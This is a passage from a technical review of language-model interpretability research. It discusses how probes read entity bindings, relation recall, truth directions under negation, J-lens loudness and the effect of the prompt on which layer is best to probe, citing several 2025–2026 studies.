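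Probes can find stored and bound associations at different tokens. At *Tower*, the model's weights can supply France, but at *Alice*, the text has not yet mentioned a country. A probe for countries would fail at *Alice* and succeed trivially at *France*, and neither result would show whether the model has linked Alice to France. The model links them through the ID they share, which has no meaning outside that prompt.

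An association stated in the prompt can also conflict with one learned in training, as in the GPT-J prompts stating that the capital of England is Oslo. The attribute lens often still recovered the true capital, so a readout at the name can reveal the learned association and miss the one in the prompt.

Later work suggests that IDs are only part of the mechanism. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval based on an entity's position in the list works well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement it with other mechanisms. For example, given "Ann loves pie", a model asked who loves pie can also find *Ann* through the word *pie* itself.

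A simple ID also cannot distinguish several facts about one entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds a grid-like representation, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. If a text says that a table was manufactured in Australia, *Australia* goes into the cell for that table and the "manufactured in" relation. Patching activations within this grid changes the model's answers systematically, so the model appears to use it.

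Bindings can change as a text goes on. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identify a small set of attention heads that pass on the updated binding and use it when the prompt contains a question about the entity. The binding shows clearly in both the queries and the keys of these heads in Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models.

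The evidence on how long a binding remains readable agrees with Bogdan and Lindsey. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a prompt assigns colours to two entities, and a probe reads the colours from a token belonging to one of them. The probe decoded that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in Pythia. The difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler, though the model could still retrieve a colour from where the text had stated it.

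### Relations at the position where the answer forms

In the last step of the three-step account of recall, attention brings in the requested attribute at the position just before the answer. Popovič and Färber (2026) asked in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* whether a probe at this position can identify the relation, for example whether the model is about to name someone's mother or spouse.

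In one method, the model is first given a sentence with the two names blanked out and then writes the sentence in full. The probe reads the position just before the second name. Because the model has already seen the whole sentence with its blanks, it can use words that come after that name.

The attention output at this position is a sum over heads, and each head's contribution is a sum over earlier tokens:

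$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, $V_h(j)$ is the value it takes from that token, and $W_{O,h}$ maps the result back into the residual stream. Popovič and Färber could therefore keep the heads separate, and also keep only the part that comes from the last token of the subject's name.

The table shows accuracy at choosing among five relations, where guessing would give 20%. The ranges cover three Llama models and one Qwen3 model.

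| What the probe receives | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention output | 75–87% | 59–66% |
| Separate heads, all tokens | 90–91% | 38–43% |
| Separate heads, last subject token only | 65% | 28–29% |

Separating the heads helps with five examples, probably because some heads specialise, but it hurts a great deal with only one. Popovič and Färber select up to 3,000 features per relation by how well they distinguish the training examples, and a single example provides very little information for that selection.

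The drop to 65% is weaker evidence against the last-token readout than it seems. Attention knockout showed that information about the relation reaches the answer position from the other words, so a probe that has to identify the relation should be less accurate without them.

Some of the drop also comes from uncertainty about which tokens are the subject. One sentence introduces the sea serpent Jörmungandr, "alternately referred to as the Midgard Serpent or World Serpent", and then names its mother. The dataset lists "World Serpent" as the subject, but the probe's evidence came mainly from "Jörmungandr", and apparently not from the last token of that name. The analysis traces the probe's decision, which may differ from how the model produced its answer. But when a text uses several names for one entity, a probe that reads the last token of the annotated name may be reading the wrong mention.

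Accuracy also varies between relations. With 16 relations to choose from, the F1 score for Llama 3.1 8B was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to, 47% for mothers and 41% for spouses. Scores tended to be lower for relations with many possible objects, as they do with LREs. Family relations have an additional problem, since more than one relation often links the same two people. For example, if Anna is Ben's mother, Ben is also Anna's child.

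### What post-training changes

Many of the models in these studies have a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, also trained to follow instructions. Whether a probe fitted on one version works on the other appears to depend on the token it reads.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock fitted probes on one version and tested them on the other, using either the average over the text's tokens or the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. The score is $d'$, which is 0 at chance. A $d'$ of 1 means the probe ranks a random AI text above a random human one 76% of the time, and a $d'$ of 2 means 92%.

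Switching versions lowered the score at the text's tokens by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, compared with 0.7 to 1.9 at the answer position in the upper third of the network. Many of the probes on the text already had the highest possible score, which could hide some losses. The short chat messages avoid this problem, and the largest loss at the text's tokens there was also small, at 0.16.

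Authorship is not a fact about an entity, and Laubrock did not compare the two positions for any property that is more like one. The result suggests that a country probe fitted at *Tower* in a base model would lose less accuracy when applied to the post-trained model than one fitted at the end of the question, but that would need testing.

A second experiment does involve cities and countries, but only at the last token of the prompt. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In two base models, the probes tended to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. They had evidently found a direction for whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word *not*. The simple statements can't be used to distinguish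 this direction from one for truth, because they are true exactly when the city and country belong together.

The base models did encode the truth of the negated statements, because probes trained directly on those statements perfectly separated the true ones from the false ones. The models used this information poorly in their own answers, with a $d'$ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After the first stage of post-training, $d'$ rose to 3.36 and 4.54, and the probes trained on simple statements also had the right sign on negated ones. A probe for "is in India" could likewise have the wrong sign on negated statements in a base model if its training sentences never deny the association.

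### Finding tokens by loudness

Trying every token and layer requires a separate probe, and labels, for each combination. Dimofte and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose. The automatic measure that picked out tokens in their maze experiment is J-lens loudness. It adds up the probability that the J-lens gives to a set $V_s$ of words related to the information sought:

$$J_s(h) = \log \sum_{v \in V_s} \text{J-lens}(h)_v$$

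The set for directions of movement in GPT-OSS-20B has 446 tokens, including *left* and related words in other languages. Dimofte and colleagues first chose the layer with the highest average loudness, and then the 20 loudest tokens in each of the model's reasoning texts. Neither step needs labels or a trained probe, although the method does require fitting the J-lens.

Probes were more accurate on loud tokens than on random ones, by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer of GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the words *left* and *right* alone do not explain the effect. Loudness for an unrelated set of words, about the maze's layout, did not predict probe accuracy.

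Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. Choosing by loudness led to layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the linear probe did slightly worse than at the best layer. Taking a middle layer would have worked about as well. The J-lens also could not replace the probe. When Dimofte and colleagues used its highest-ranked direction as the prediction, accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B was 0.27, barely above chance.

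This is only indirect evidence about entities. The study covers one environment and one kind of decodable information, and a second test, on the contents of the maze's cells, was inconclusive because the probes could hardly decode them. A model working through a maze also repeatedly returns to its next move, so that move is easier to read at some tokens than at others. The name "Eiffel Tower" has only three or four tokens, and the last is already the obvious one to probe.

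Loudness could also miss attributes that an activation encodes without promoting the corresponding words. Currencies, for example, rank very low in the entity lens, yet an LRE still gives the model's answer for some countries, so a search for loud currency words might have missed those activations. Searching by loudness seems more promising for longer texts, where it is hard to guess in advance when the model may bring up a landmark's country.

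### How the prompt moves the best layer

Asking the model for a place's coordinates first made little difference to how well Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked. But a prompt can also change which layer is best to probe, and the clearest evidence of this comes from work on ordinary words.

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 common English nouns in eight models. They showed each model a noun with 16 others and had the model pick the two most closely related to it, repeating this until the noun had appeared with every other noun. They used each model's choices to calculate a similarity for every pair of nouns, then correlated these similarities with those between the nouns' activations at each layer.

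The study obtained each word's activations in four ways. Three used a single prompt, which was either a question about the word's meaning or the instructions for one of two association tasks. The fourth averaged the word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences containing it. The match with the model's choices was closest about 30% of the way through the network on average for the single prompts, and at about 72% for the average over sentences. The average over sentences also gave a weaker match overall, with a mean correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 for the single prompts.

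Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes different senses and topics, which dilutes the word's meaning. That would explain the weaker match better than it explains the later peak. The comparison also changes the wording along with the averaging, because the single prompts draw attention to the word and the ordinary sentences do not. Scoring one ordinary sentence at a time would help separate the two effects.

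Averaging over sentences might do less harm to named entities than to a noun such as *bank*, which has several senses to mix, because a name like "Eiffel Tower" nearly always means the same thing. The study also measures overall similarity between words, and two landmarks can be similar without being in the same country. But athletes show a related effect. The LRE for their sports kept working in later layers of GPT-J when a bare list replaced the full sentences. Comparing two prompts at a single fixed layer could therefore make a shift in depth look like a loss of information.
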